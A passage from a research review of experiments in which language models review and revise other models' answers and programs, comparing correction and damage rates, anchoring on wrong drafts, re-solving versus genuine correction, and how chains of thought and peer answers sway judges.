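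The 90% example is an extrapolation. In Zhang and Shrestha's main experiment, the most accurate generator paired with a stronger reviewer was Qwen3-8B, which solved 80.6% of the mathematics problems. A generator that solved 90% of them would probably leave harder errors, so the correction rate might be lower. The damage rate might be lower too, because a reviewer stronger than that generator could solve most of the problems itself. When Zhang and Shrestha switched thinking on for three Qwen models, accuracy on 500 problems rose to between 96% and 98%, and accuracy after review was within a point of the stronger model's accuracy alone. A damage rate of 7.4% would have lowered accuracy by about seven points, so the true rate must have been much lower.

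### Claude and Codex on programming problems

Xiang and colleagues tested stronger models on harder problems. Claude Opus 4.7 or Codex GPT-5.5 wrote a program for each problem, and then either the same model or the other one reviewed it. The 116 medium and hard problems came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and were all published after both models' training data ended.

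The reviewer could not run code, and hidden tests determined whether its final version passed. The results cover only the 116 problems for which every combination produced a usable program, so they leave out crashes and time-outs.

| Generator | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts spoiled | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) | 71.6% | 89.7% |
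| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) | 91.4% | 91.4% |

Both reviews of Codex's programs produced gains that remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The loss from Codex's review of Claude's programs also remains significant, but only just (adjusted p = 0.046). The paper's "regression rate" is a share of all 116 problems, so it is lower than the damage rate. For Codex reviewing Claude, the regression rate is 11.2% and the damage rate is 12.3%.

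Here both reviewers read the same drafts, unlike the reviewers in Zhang and Shrestha's pairs. On Codex's programs, Claude fixed five more than Codex did and spoiled one fewer, so the stronger reviewer helped mainly by correcting more errors. On Claude's programs, the two fixed the same number, but Codex spoiled 13 and Claude only three, so the stronger reviewer's advantage there came entirely from spoiling fewer correct programs.

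However, the second comparison is between a model reviewing its own work and one reviewing another model's. A model may leave its own programs alone because it wrote them. In Zhang and Shrestha's checks, models kept nearly all of their right answers when they reviewed their own work. Claude's tendency to leave its own programs alone is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat right programs from a different but equally good model.

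The table also shows that rates carry over poorly from one generator to another. Claude corrected 79% of Codex's wrong programs but only 30% of its own. The 30% is a rough figure because Claude had only ten wrong programs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. If Codex had reviewed Claude's programs at the same rates as its own, it would have fixed about six and spoiled about eight, a net loss of two programs rather than the actual ten.

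Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already caught most of the errors that a reader could find. Working alone, Claude took an average of 86 seconds per problem, compared with 39 for Codex. Claude's higher starting score could also explain the result. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it includes only one pair of models, and they differ in accuracy. After Claude reviewed Codex, 104 programs passed, compared with 96 in the reverse order. This difference is not significant, so the experiment does not clearly show that either order is better.

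### What the reviewers changed

Xiang and colleagues read some of the changes by hand. In one of its few successful reviews of Claude's work, Codex found that a program was counting the wrong thing and replaced its method with a correct one. On another problem, Claude's working solution tracked a running median in a sorted list. Codex rewrote it with a different data structure, and the new program failed. Codex also broke one of its own programs by deleting a small check that handled an edge case.

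The researchers conclude from such examples that helpful reviews tend to repair one fault, while harmful ones tend to discard a working design. They describe this pattern as their interpretation, and did not count how often each reviewer rewrote a program. Two of their examples support the pattern less than they first appear to. According to their own table of cases, the careful local repair they credit to Claude was one Codex made to its own program. The deleted check does not fit the pattern either, because it was a small edit rather than a rewrite.

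In at least one of the 26 corrections, Codex's program failed only because it was wrapped in formatting marks that the grading software could not read, and Claude's version passed because it removed them. That fix would be useful in practice, but a simple cleanup script could have made it. The paper gives no count of such cases, but if several of Codex's 33 failures were of this kind, the 79% correction rate overstates how well Claude found errors in the code.

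The prompt may also have led Codex to spoil correct programs. It called for improvements to efficiency as well as correctness and required a full program every time, with no separate step for deciding whether to intervene. Xiang and colleagues think Codex may have used this freedom to rewrite more than necessary.

### Why code was the worst domain in one study and not in the other

Stronger reviewers corrected about 10% of wrong programs in the first study of code and 79% in the second, probably mainly because the reviewer in the second could solve a larger share of those problems. In Zhang and Shrestha's code tasks, no model in any pair passed more than 43.9% alone, and the stronger model could solve only 21% of the problems that its generator had got wrong. In the second study, Claude failed only ten of the 116 problems alone, so it could solve at least 23 of the 33 (70%) that Codex failed.

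The gap between the paired models also differed. It averaged about 6 points in the first study's code pairs, smaller than in any other domain, while Claude was almost 20 points better than Codex. Across all four domains, Zhang and Shrestha found that the gain over the draft grew by 8.2 points for every 10 points of gap. The models ran with thinking off in the first study and at high reasoning effort in the second. The first study's tasks also often depend on the details of particular software libraries, whereas contest problems are self-contained.

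None of this explains the damage rates. Stronger reviewers spoiled 10.7% of right programs in the first study, and Claude spoiled 6% of Codex's (five of 83). That difference is much smaller than the difference in corrections, and with so few programs, Claude's true damage rate could well be as high as the first study's.

### Frontier models from late 2026

Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies. A few later tests count changes to answers, though the models in them mostly review their own work. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed its own solutions to 500 real software problems, guided by a set of checking procedures. The review fixed eight failing solutions and broke two passing ones. The reported totals imply that 407 solutions were right beforehand, which would mean the review fixed about 9% of the wrong solutions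 and broke 0.5% of the right ones. The difference between eight and two is not statistically significant (p = 0.11), but GPT-5.5 left most programs as they were.

*SIRIS* (2026) asked thirteen models whether to keep or abandon recommendations from a flawed simulator, then had them review their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and made 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same generation, corrected 17 and made 15 new errors, a net gain of only two.

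Other tests have the newest models review other models' work but record only whether they accept or reject it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, judge changes to real software projects. Each reviewer judged 2,180 implementations. Half were wrong, and each wrong one was paired with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. The reviewers did not know who had written the code, and unlike those in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, they could write and run tests.

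The ten reviewers' verdicts were right 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three OpenAI models were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Each reviewer rejected wrong code at most about 15 percentage points more often than correct code. Strictness did not track coding ability, since Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the best and worst of the ten at writing the code, were both lenient.

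A strict reviewer of this kind would raise many false alarms on mostly correct work. If 950 of 1,000 changes were right, it would reject at least 390 of those 950. Even if it also caught all 50 wrong changes, it would reject about eight right changes for each wrong one.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, found similar but milder leniency. Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed 90 changes to the web framework Django, 55 wrong and 35 correct, at three effort settings. Across all nine combinations of model and effort setting, the reviewers rejected 205 of 495 wrong changes (41%) and 27 of 315 correct ones (9%). Even the best combination accepted 45% of the wrong changes, so it could have corrected at most 55% of them if it had edited only what it rejected.

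These results look much worse than Claude Opus 4.7's 79% correction rate, but the errors were harder to find. In Cuadron and Gupta's test, a coding agent had submitted the wrong implementations as finished, usually after they passed its own tests. Shen and colleagues chose wrong changes that had passed the standard tests and failed only stronger ones. Testing had therefore already removed many of the easy-to-find errors from both sets.

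The labels are also open to dispute. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes in the Django study, the original request may not have included the behavior that the failing test checks, so some apparent misses may have been reasonable judgments. Cuadron and Gupta relied on specifications that models had written and checked without human review.

A test with easier code gave almost the opposite result. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) contains a correct and a buggy description of each of 114 digital circuit designs. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged about 97% of these descriptions correctly and were right about both versions for 94% of the designs. In Cuadron and Gupta's test, the reviewers told the two versions apart in only 4% to 19% of pairs. Most of the circuit reviewers' mistakes were rejections of correct designs. This was also true on a harder set, where the best reviewer was right about both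 versions 77% of the time.

A false rejection becomes a new error only if the repair that follows spoils the correct answer. Cuadron and Gupta told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra at random that correct work had failed a check, and let them try to repair it. About 98% of these unnecessary repairs left the work correct. If the generator made the repairs and kept its work correct equally often, a reviewer that wrongly rejected half of the correct drafts would cause only about 1% of all correct drafts to be spoiled. However, the models in that experiment were given no reason for the rejection. Tanveer's results, in which three of 18 false rejections led to spoiled answers, suggest that a detailed but mistaken critique may do more harm.

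## Does the gain come from correcting the draft or from solving the problem again?

The studies so far count a correction whenever a wrong draft is followed by a right answer, even if the reviewer ignored the draft and solved the problem itself (re-solving). If 33% of the drafts are right, a reviewer that can solve 90% of the questions on its own could raise accuracy by 57 points without reading any of the drafts.

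Telling correction from re-solving therefore requires knowing what the reviewer would have answered without the draft.

### Reviewing an empty draft

Ning and colleagues collected four answers to each question. The generator and the reviewer each answered alone from the same prompt. The reviewer also answered twice using the same review prompt, once with the generator's real draft and once with an empty draft. For multiple-choice questions, the empty draft had the layout of a real one, but its two reasons were generic sentences and its answer was an arbitrary letter.

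The accuracy of these answers splits the gain from review into three parts:

- The re-solving effect is the reviewer's accuracy alone minus the generator's accuracy alone.
- The scaffold effect is the accuracy with an empty draft minus the reviewer's accuracy alone. It measures what the review prompt and the format of a draft contribute.
- The content effect is the accuracy with the real draft minus the accuracy with an empty one. Only this part depends on what the generator wrote.

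In one pair of models, Gemini 3 Flash reviewed drafts by GPT-4o-mini, and in the other, GPT-5-mini reviewed drafts by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The tests used 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science from GPQA Diamond, 451 multiple-choice expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and 1,054 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

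| Questions | Reviewer | Generator alone | Reviewer alone | Empty draft reviewed | Real draft reviewed | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Gemini 3 Flash | 33.3 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 87.4 | −3.0 |
| GPQA | GPT-5-mini | 61.6 | 76.3 | 74.7 | 79.3 | +4.5 |
| HLE | Gemini 3 Flash | 11.3 | 41.7 | 39.9 | 37.5 | −2.4 |
| HLE | GPT-5-mini | 12.6 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 20.2 | +1.8 |
| Code | Gemini 3 Flash | 28.5 | 43.1 | 86.0 | 78.1 | −7.9 |
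| Code | GPT-5-mini | 50.6 | 61.1 | 87.0 | 83.9 | −3.1 |

In the first row, review raised accuracy by 54 points, from 33.3% to 87.4%. Re-solving the problems added 56.6 points (89.9 − 33.3) and the scaffold added 0.5 (90.4 − 89.9), while the content of the drafts lowered accuracy by 3.0 (87.4 − 90.4). That loss could be due to chance, as could the content effects in the other three multiple-choice rows.

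The results for individual questions also suggest that the gain comes mostly from solving the problem again. Gemini 3 Flash corrected 110 (83%) of GPT-4o-mini's 132 wrong GPQA drafts and made only three of the 66 right ones wrong. It had also solved 105 of the 110 questions it corrected without seeing a draft, and when given an empty draft, it answered 116 of the 132 correctly.

Solving the problem again can also explain why a reviewer damages correct drafts. On HLE, GPT-5-mini reviewed 57 correct drafts and changed 37 of them to wrong answers, a damage rate of 65%. That left 20 correct answers, close to the 15 it got on the same questions when working alone. Some of those 37 drafts may have been lucky guesses, since the generator got only 12.6% of the questions right.

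### Longer drafts are harder to ignore

Each multiple-choice draft in this experiment contained only two one-line reasons and an answer letter, so the reviewer had little to correct and little that could mislead it. The prompt also asked the reviewer to finish with its "own best answer", which encourages it to solve the question again.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had eleven reasoning models answer questions alone and then with a complete but wrong draft solution, which the prompt told them to check first. The researchers chose questions that strong open models answered correctly only some of the time. On the GPQA questions, the wrong draft lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 57.6% to 34.2%. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 58.6% to 20.5% and GPT-5 from 91.1% to 84.8%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99.4%.

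Most of these models were clearly not solving the problems again as if they had no draft. But the comparison covers only wrong drafts, and Cheng and colleagues found that correct drafts generally raised accuracy. The comparison therefore shows that long drafts can strongly influence a reviewer, but not whether a realistic mix of right and wrong drafts would raise or lower accuracy.

### Code: a useful template and a harmful draft

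On the programming problems, by contrast, Gemini 3 Flash solved 43.1% alone but 86.0% when it reviewed an empty draft, a scaffold effect of almost 43 points. The empty draft was a few lines of valid Python that did nothing. Removing the name of the required function from it made almost no difference.

Ning and colleagues suggest that the stub turns the task into finishing a submission, including the parts that read the input and print the output. If so, many of the reviewer's failures when it worked alone probably came from how it packaged the program, since an empty stub gives no help with the algorithm. The benefit also depends on the model, because GPT-4o-mini did no better as the reviewer with a stub than without one.

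Compared with the stub, the generators' real programs lowered accuracy by 7.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 points for GPT-5-mini, both statistically significant losses. For GPT-5-mini, the loss grew from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones. Ning and colleagues think a weak program leads the reviewer to keep poor structural choices and edit the program when it should start again.

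Wrong drafts did nearly all of the harm. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 527 of GPT-4o-mini's 754 failing programs, but it solved 608 of the same problems when it started from a stub. On the 300 problems where the draft was already right, it finished with 296 correct programs after seeing the draft and 298 after seeing the stub. The right drafts couldn't help much because Gemini could solve nearly all of those problems without them.

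Without the empty drafts, this review would have looked like a clear success, because it beat the generator by 49.6 points and the reviewer working alone by 35.0. A fair comparison with the reviewer alone therefore needs a prompt under which the reviewer performs well, and the plain instruction to write a program was evidently not such a prompt.

### When the stronger model writes the draft

Ning and colleagues also had the weaker model in each pair review the stronger model's drafts. In this setup, the content of the drafts helped. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini answered 30.8% of the questions correctly with an empty draft and 57.6% with a draft by Gemini 3 Flash, a content effect of 26.8 points. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reviewing GPT-5-mini, the effect was 14.6 points. On code, the effects for the two pairs were 25.1 and 3.2 points.

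A draft can help the reviewer even when the review lowers accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's review of Gemini 3 Flash's GPQA drafts lowered their accuracy by 32 points, from 89.9%. Review also lowered the accuracy of GPT-5-mini's drafts, from 77.3% to 72.2%. In both cases, the reviewer still did better than it would have done alone.

On code, the weaker reviewers did improve the stronger models' drafts. GPT-4o-mini, which solved only 28.2% of the problems on its own, raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 43.7% to 51.6%. This fits the idea that many of the failing programs had a sound algorithm but faulty packaging, which a weaker model could repair.

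### A second yardstick: the stronger model alone

Empty drafts are useful for research, but most people considering a review step could more simply give the question to the stronger model and skip the draft. Zhang and Shrestha argue that studies should report two gains from review. The gain over the generator is the accuracy after review minus the generator's accuracy alone. The gain over the stronger model is the accuracy after review minus the accuracy of whichever model is better alone.

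The difference between the two models' accuracies is the capability gap. When the stronger model is the reviewer:

gain over the generator = capability gap + gain over the stronger model

The largest gain over the generator in the study was in mathematics, where Qwen3-8B's review raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 33.2 points. But Qwen's own score was 39.6 points higher than Llama's, so the reviewed answers were 6.4 points less accurate than those Qwen produced alone. Working from Llama's drafts made the result worse, although the usual comparison with Llama's original score shows a large improvement.

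Most of the other pairs followed the same pattern. Review by the stronger model usually improved on the generator's score, but it significantly improved on the stronger model's own score in only one of 48 cases. On average, it scored 3.1 points lower than the stronger model alone (4.5 points lower in mathematics, 3.5 in code, 2.7 in reasoning and 1.7 in knowledge). When the capability gap between the two models was wider, review tended to gain more over the generator but do worse relative to the stronger model alone, by 1.8 points for every 10 points of gap.

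In their counts, stronger reviewers correctly answered 8.7% of all questions after missing them when working alone. This includes 5.8% where they kept a correct draft and 2.9% where they solved a question that both models had missed. But they got 11.7% of all questions wrong after solving them alone, mostly after reading a wrong draft. The difference of about three points accounts for the 3.1-point drop.

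Zhang and Shrestha call it capability transfer when a wrong draft becomes a right final answer and the reviewer could also have answered correctly alone. Capability transfer added 8.4 points to the generators' accuracy. The average net gain was 7.6 points, so capability transfer accounts for all of it and offsets some losses elsewhere.

The reviewers could have corrected more drafts. Working alone, they had solved 18.2% of the questions where the draft was wrong, but they kept fewer than half of those answers when reviewing. In Ning and colleagues' GPQA experiment, Gemini 3 Flash kept 105 of 114 such answers, or 92%. Zhang and Shrestha's reviewers may have kept fewer because they were mostly smaller models, read full solutions and were told to keep a draft if it was correct. The two studies suggest that a stronger reviewer gives its own answer when the draft is short and easy to dismiss,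 and that a full solution makes it more likely to adopt the generator's answer.

### How much the weaker model could contribute

The stronger model alone is a hard baseline to beat if the weaker model can add little. Zhang and Shrestha measure how much it could add by the headroom, the share of questions that only the weaker model answers correctly. Always picking the right answer when either model had one would raise accuracy above the stronger model's by exactly this amount.

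The headroom depends on the capability gap and on how often exactly one of the two models is right:

headroom = (share of questions that exactly one model gets right − capability gap) / 2

Exactly one of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B was right on about 42% of the problems. Qwen was 39.6 points more accurate overall, so Llama alone was right on only about 1.2% of them (half the difference between 42 and 39.6). Even if Qwen had kept all its own correct answers and adopted all of Llama's, its accuracy would have risen by only about 1.2 points. Reading Llama's drafts lowered its accuracy by much more than that.

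Across the 48 pairs, the average headroom was 7.5 points, so many of the weaker models had something to contribute. Most of that headroom was lost in review, after which even a perfect choice between the original draft and the final answer would have scored only 0.6 points above the stronger model alone. Pairs with more headroom also did not get detectably better results from review once the researchers accounted for the capability gap.

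The two coding agents from the previous section show the same pattern with more capable models. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, Codex's programs passed slightly less often after Claude's review than Claude's own programs did (89.7% against 91.4%). The difference is two programs out of 116, so the study does not show that the drafts did harm. Codex followed by Claude's review cost $0.44 and took 112 seconds per problem, compared with about $0.23 and 86 seconds for Claude alone. The review alone cost slightly more than having Claude solve the problem from scratch.

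Zhang and Shrestha estimate that review by the stronger model takes 2.8 times as much computation as using that model alone. Much of the extra computation goes to reading the draft, and the reviewer still writes nearly as much as it would without one. A system could instead use the same two model calls to have both models answer independently, then choose between their answers.

### What a draft can still add

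On 2.9% of questions, stronger reviewers gave the right answer even though both models had missed it alone. These cases are the best candidates for error correction, because choosing between the models' independent answers could not have produced the right one. On another 1.9% of questions, both models were right alone but the same reviewers gave a wrong answer, so the net gain from the two groups was about one percentage point.

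Even the 2.9% may not come entirely from the drafts, because changing the prompt can change a model's answer. Ning and colleagues' results allow a rough check. Across their four multiple-choice comparisons with a stronger reviewer, there were 613 questions that neither model answered correctly alone. The reviewers got 66 of these right with real drafts and 68 with empty ones. Only GPT-5-mini on GPQA did clearly better with real drafts, solving 13 of 31 such questions, compared with six with empty drafts.

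However, capability transfer may include cases where the reviewer checked the draft. Zhang and Shrestha define it by the outcome, so it covers every case where the reviewer could have solved the question alone, even if the reviewer reached the answer by finding the error in the draft. Re-solving in Ning and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation. Both studies show that the reviewer often didn't need the draft, but the reviewer may still have used it.

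There is some evidence that checking is easier than solving. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then judged each step of their own work. Measured against human annotators' verdicts, the models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is a modest test, since a model that approved every step would score the same on both measures. But the higher scores for judging suggest that a reviewer can find some errors in work that it could not have produced without mistakes.

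A wrong draft can also contain useful work. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the evidence needed to answer a question and either another model's answer or a neutral placeholder. The other model's answer lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 points, an effect indistinguishable from zero, because the help and the harm nearly cancelled out.

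They looked more closely at 87 wrong answers by Kimi K2.6 to questions that require combining several facts. Seeing Kimi's wrong answer raised the second model's score by 19.1 points on the 69 questions it could not solve alone, and lowered it by 22.8 points on the 18 it could. Part of this difference is inevitable, since a model that has already failed a question can hardly do worse on it. But in 86% of the cases where the wrong answer helped, the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning. Kimi had drawn the wrong conclusion from the relevant facts, which the second model could then use. The one-line reasons in Ning and colleagues' study could provide little help of this kind.

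Review sometimes gets more answers right than either model alone. In Bui and Mai's multiple-choice test of 1,000 questions, GPT-5.4-mini got only ten more right when it reviewed Haiku-5-5's drafts than when it answered alone. But when GPT-5.4-nano wrote the drafts, the best reviewer reached 78.0%, below the 80.3% that one of the available models reached without a draft. The prompts for answering and reviewing also differed, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the draft.

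Using the stronger model alone is not always possible. If a person wrote the work, or a company must use a particular generator, the choice is between the draft as it stands and the draft after review. The gain over the generator is then the right measure of whether the review is useful, even if all of that gain comes from the reviewer solving the problem again.

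## Why do reviewers accept wrong reasoning that they would not have written?

One of Zhang and Shrestha's mathematics problems was to find how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These numbers are the squares of primes, and the largest is 961, the square of 31, so the answer is the number of primes up to 31, which is 11. Llama-3.1-8B considered only primes "less than 31", so its list ended at 29 and it answered 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 on its own. When it reviewed Llama's solution, it correctly wrote that the primes must be less than or equal to 31, but then repeated the list ending at 29 and answered 10.

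Qwen fixed the faulty condition but kept the faulty result. Anchoring occurs when a draft sways a reviewer that would have answered differently without it. Zhang and Shrestha measured it on questions that the reviewer had solved alone but the generator had got wrong. Averaged over the model pairs, the final answer was right on only 40% of these questions when the stronger model reviewed, and on 17% when the weaker one did.

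When stronger reviewers were right alone but wrong after reading the draft, 53% of their final answers matched the draft's wrong answer. That figure alone is weak evidence of copying, since two models working separately often choose the same wrong option. The code tasks give clearer evidence. No reviewer working alone wrote a program identical to the generator's, but after review the final program was identical to the draft on 21% of the tasks.

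Stronger reviewers kept 60% of their own answers when the two models were at least 14 points apart, and 33% when the gap was smaller. They also kept more when their own solution was short (54% for the shortest quarter, 39% for the longest), perhaps because they switch answers more readily on problems that are hard for them. Neither the draft's length nor the generator's confidence in it was associated with how often reviewers kept their answers. Zhang and Shrestha did not examine what happens inside the reviewer, so the mechanism is unknown.

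### Ruling out other causes

The reviewers had already answered each of these questions correctly once, so they would probably get a few wrong on any second attempt. To measure this, Zhang and Shrestha used the same reviewers, prompt and questions, but replaced the other model's solution with the reviewer's own. In mathematics, the reviewers kept 467 of the 468 right answers that only they had found, compared with 306 when they reviewed the other model's solutions. On the knowledge questions, they kept 449 of 493, compared with 218. In an earlier run, Ministral-8B kept all 22 such answers when it reviewed its own work and none when it reviewed Qwen3-8B's.

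The review prompt and the second attempt therefore explain only a small part of the losses. But self-review doesn't show that these models judge solutions well, because a model that kept every solution it saw would also score 100% on this test.

Gong and colleagues ran a control without that weakness. They had a model reconsider its answer after seeing another model's message, and compared this with giving it the same number of attempts but no message. On a set of database queries, DeepSeek's answers went from right to wrong nine times with the message and never without it.

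The instruction to keep a correct draft makes the draft the default, but it was evidently not why reviewers accepted wrong reasoning. Zhang and Shrestha removed the instruction in four pairings and told the reviewer to solve the question and write down its answer before reading the draft. The reviewers kept 55% of their right answers, compared with 61% under the original prompt.

This test also shows that the reviewers lost their correct answers mostly before writing anything down. When the answer they wrote first was right and the draft was wrong, they kept their answer 143 times out of 144. But a language model processes its whole prompt before it writes anything, so telling it to ignore the draft does not hide the draft. On the knowledge questions, only about 65% of the answers written first matched what the reviewer had answered when working alone. Across all four pairings, more than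 half of those that differed were the draft's answer. In mathematics, the reviewers often skipped writing their own answer first.

Zhang and Shrestha also tried a third model call, in which the reviewer saw its own earlier solution and the generator's side by side, without labels. Where only the reviewer had been right, it now ended with the right answer 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 42% after ordinary review. (These figures combine stronger and weaker reviewers.) But where only the generator had been right, the share of right answers fell from 86% to between 53% and 60%, because the reviewer was now anchored on its own answer and often went back to its mistake.

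Seeing both solutions helped stronger reviewers but hurt weaker ones. On questions that exactly one of the two models had solved, stronger reviewers were right 56% of the time after ordinary review and about 75% after seeing both solutions, slightly above the 73% they scored alone. Weaker reviewers fell from 71% to about 60%. So the loss from anchoring is avoidable when the reviewer is the better model, but nearly all of the recovery comes from the reviewer returning to the answer it would have given alone.

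Committing to an answer first does not always protect a reviewer, however. In one of Gong and colleagues' tests, the model answered from its own evidence before it saw the other model's message. When the message was wrong, it still gave up right answers about as often as when it saw the message from the start. It is unclear why the two studies disagree, but having a full solution of their own to compare with the draft may have helped Zhang and Shrestha's reviewers.

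Gong and colleagues also tested whether models defer to a message because it comes from another model. Relabelling the message as unverified tool output, or removing any mention of its source, made no detectable difference to how often it overrode right answers. Telling models explicitly to prioritise the evidence did not help either. Two annotators read the chains of thought from cases where a right answer was overridden, and they agreed almost every time that the model had cited the relevant evidence and then adopted the other model's wrong conclusion.

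Overall, the models in this study abandoned 11.1% of the answers they could get right from the evidence alone. That rate seems much lower than the losses Zhang and Shrestha found, but it includes the many cases in which the message was right. When GPT-4o-mini received wrong database queries, it got 11 of the 17 queries wrong that it could write correctly without them. The researchers checked 82 lost answers from their question-answering tasks, and in 77 the model had switched to the wrong answer given in the message.

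### Showing and hiding the chain of thought

A reviewer that sees only the generator's final answer has less to copy, but it may also miss evidence in the chain of thought that the answer is wrong. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested ten models as judges, showing them either the answer alone or the answer with its chain of thought. The judges had to say, without reasoning first, whether they were sure the answer was correct.

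The table covers 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The published figures are shares of all answers, and the table converts them to shares of the wrong answers and shares of the right answers. Here, a judge "rejects" an answer if it is not sure the answer is correct.

| Generator | Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | With chain | Right answers rejected: answer only | With chain |
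|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 23% | 91% | 26% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 17% | 87% | 6% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 63% | 8% | 22% |

With Qwen3-8B's chains, the weak judge accepted wrong answers far more often. Claude caught them much more often, but it also rejected nearly half of the right ones. Its verdicts were still more accurate overall (84.0%, up from 75.8%) because 77% of the answers were wrong. If most of the answers had been right, the same change would have made its verdicts less accurate.

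Every judge tested accepted more wrong answers when shown DeepSeek-V3.1's chains. Claude accepted about five times as many as it did without them, and it also rejected more right answers. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's chains look plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. They did not test this directly, and the two generators also made different mistakes.

In mathematics, too, weak judges accepted more wrong answers when they saw the chain of thought. Tu and colleagues took 70 right and 70 wrong answers to competition problems, and Qwen3-14B accepted 34% of the wrong ones without the reasoning and 87% with it. On easier word problems, the same leniency raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 75% to 95%, because 94% of the answers were right. A judge that accepted every answer would have been 94% accurate.

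*SLMJury* (2026) also reports that judges tend to accept by default. Its three best small judges made about 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers. That share depends partly on how many of the answers were wrong.

The judges were also sensitive to how smoothly the chain read. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences at the start of Qwen3-8B's chains, including one about the length of the Earth's orbit. The share of answers that GPT-4o accepted fell from 49% to 18%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's acceptance fell from 24% to 1%. Since 45% of the answers in this sample were right, DeepSeek-V3.1 must have rejected nearly all the correct ones. Putting the same sentences at the end of the chain had less effect on most judges. Making the sentences false, for example by giving the orbit as 100 days, usually lowered acceptance a little further.

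These judges are all old models now, and a judge that works through the problem before giving its verdict may be less easily swayed. But the results show that hiding the chain of thought from the judge is sometimes better, especially when the judge is weak.

### The effect of the stated answer

A chain of thought usually ends with a line that gives the answer, and small models can follow this line even when it contradicts the steps before it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, changed only the last line of correct solutions to GSM8K word problems, so that it contradicted the steps. Each model then received the question with the altered solution and gave an answer. Mistral-7B was right every time with the original last line and 2% of the time with the altered one. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, fell from 85% to 39%, while Qwen2.5-32B barely changed (96% to 94%).

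Size may not explain all of that difference, because the smaller models were given a more emphatic wrong ending. In a separate test, Garcia also corrupted the steps. Qwen2.5-3B was right 40% of the time when only the last line was wrong, and 95% of the time when only the steps were wrong.

Garcia's models were completing a solution and had not been asked to check it. Gong and colleagues ran experiments that are closer to review. They rewrote messages to reverse the conclusion but kept the citations and step-by-step format. In all 11 combinations of model and task, the second model's accuracy fell when a right conclusion was made wrong and rose when a wrong one was made right. When they changed only the answer line and one sentence stating the conclusion, the effect was statistically significant in four of nine combinations. The stated answer therefore has some influence by itself, and more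 when the reasoning supports it.

Reviewers can also adopt a model's intermediate results. In the prime-counting example, Qwen reused a list from the middle of Llama's solution, and hiding only the final answer would not have prevented this. The reviewers in Ning and colleagues' code experiment similarly seemed to keep the structure of weak programs.

### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

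Qu and colleagues had four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions, then showed each model the answers of six fictional peers, without reasons, and asked again. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, up from 15.6% when the peers were divided. When all six gave the right answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, up from 32.7%. Unanimity therefore raised the rate of abandoning right answers by more than twice as many percentage points as the rate of correcting wrong ones.

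That comparison exaggerates the asymmetry because the right answer already had the most support among the divided peers. Three of them gave it, and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. This raises the starting point for corrections and lowers it for new errors. Without the baseline, the gap between 62.9% and 51.5% is much smaller, and part of it may arise because the questions that the models first got wrong were harder.

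Another of their results suggests that the models could hardly tell good advice from bad. When a model's first answer was wrong, it switched to the peers' answer 51.5% of the time if that answer was right and 56.8% of the time if it was also wrong. These figures are averages, and the models differed widely. When the peers were unanimous, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its right answers and corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones, while Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4% and corrected 5.0%.

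Calling some peers "team leader" or "research director" made the models more likely to choose those peers' answer, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. Asking the models to think step by step reduced the harm from wrong peers (from 63.9% to 36.5%) but also reduced corrections. Prompting the models after their second answer to reflect and revise if necessary had a similar effect, mainly because it led them to return to their first answer.

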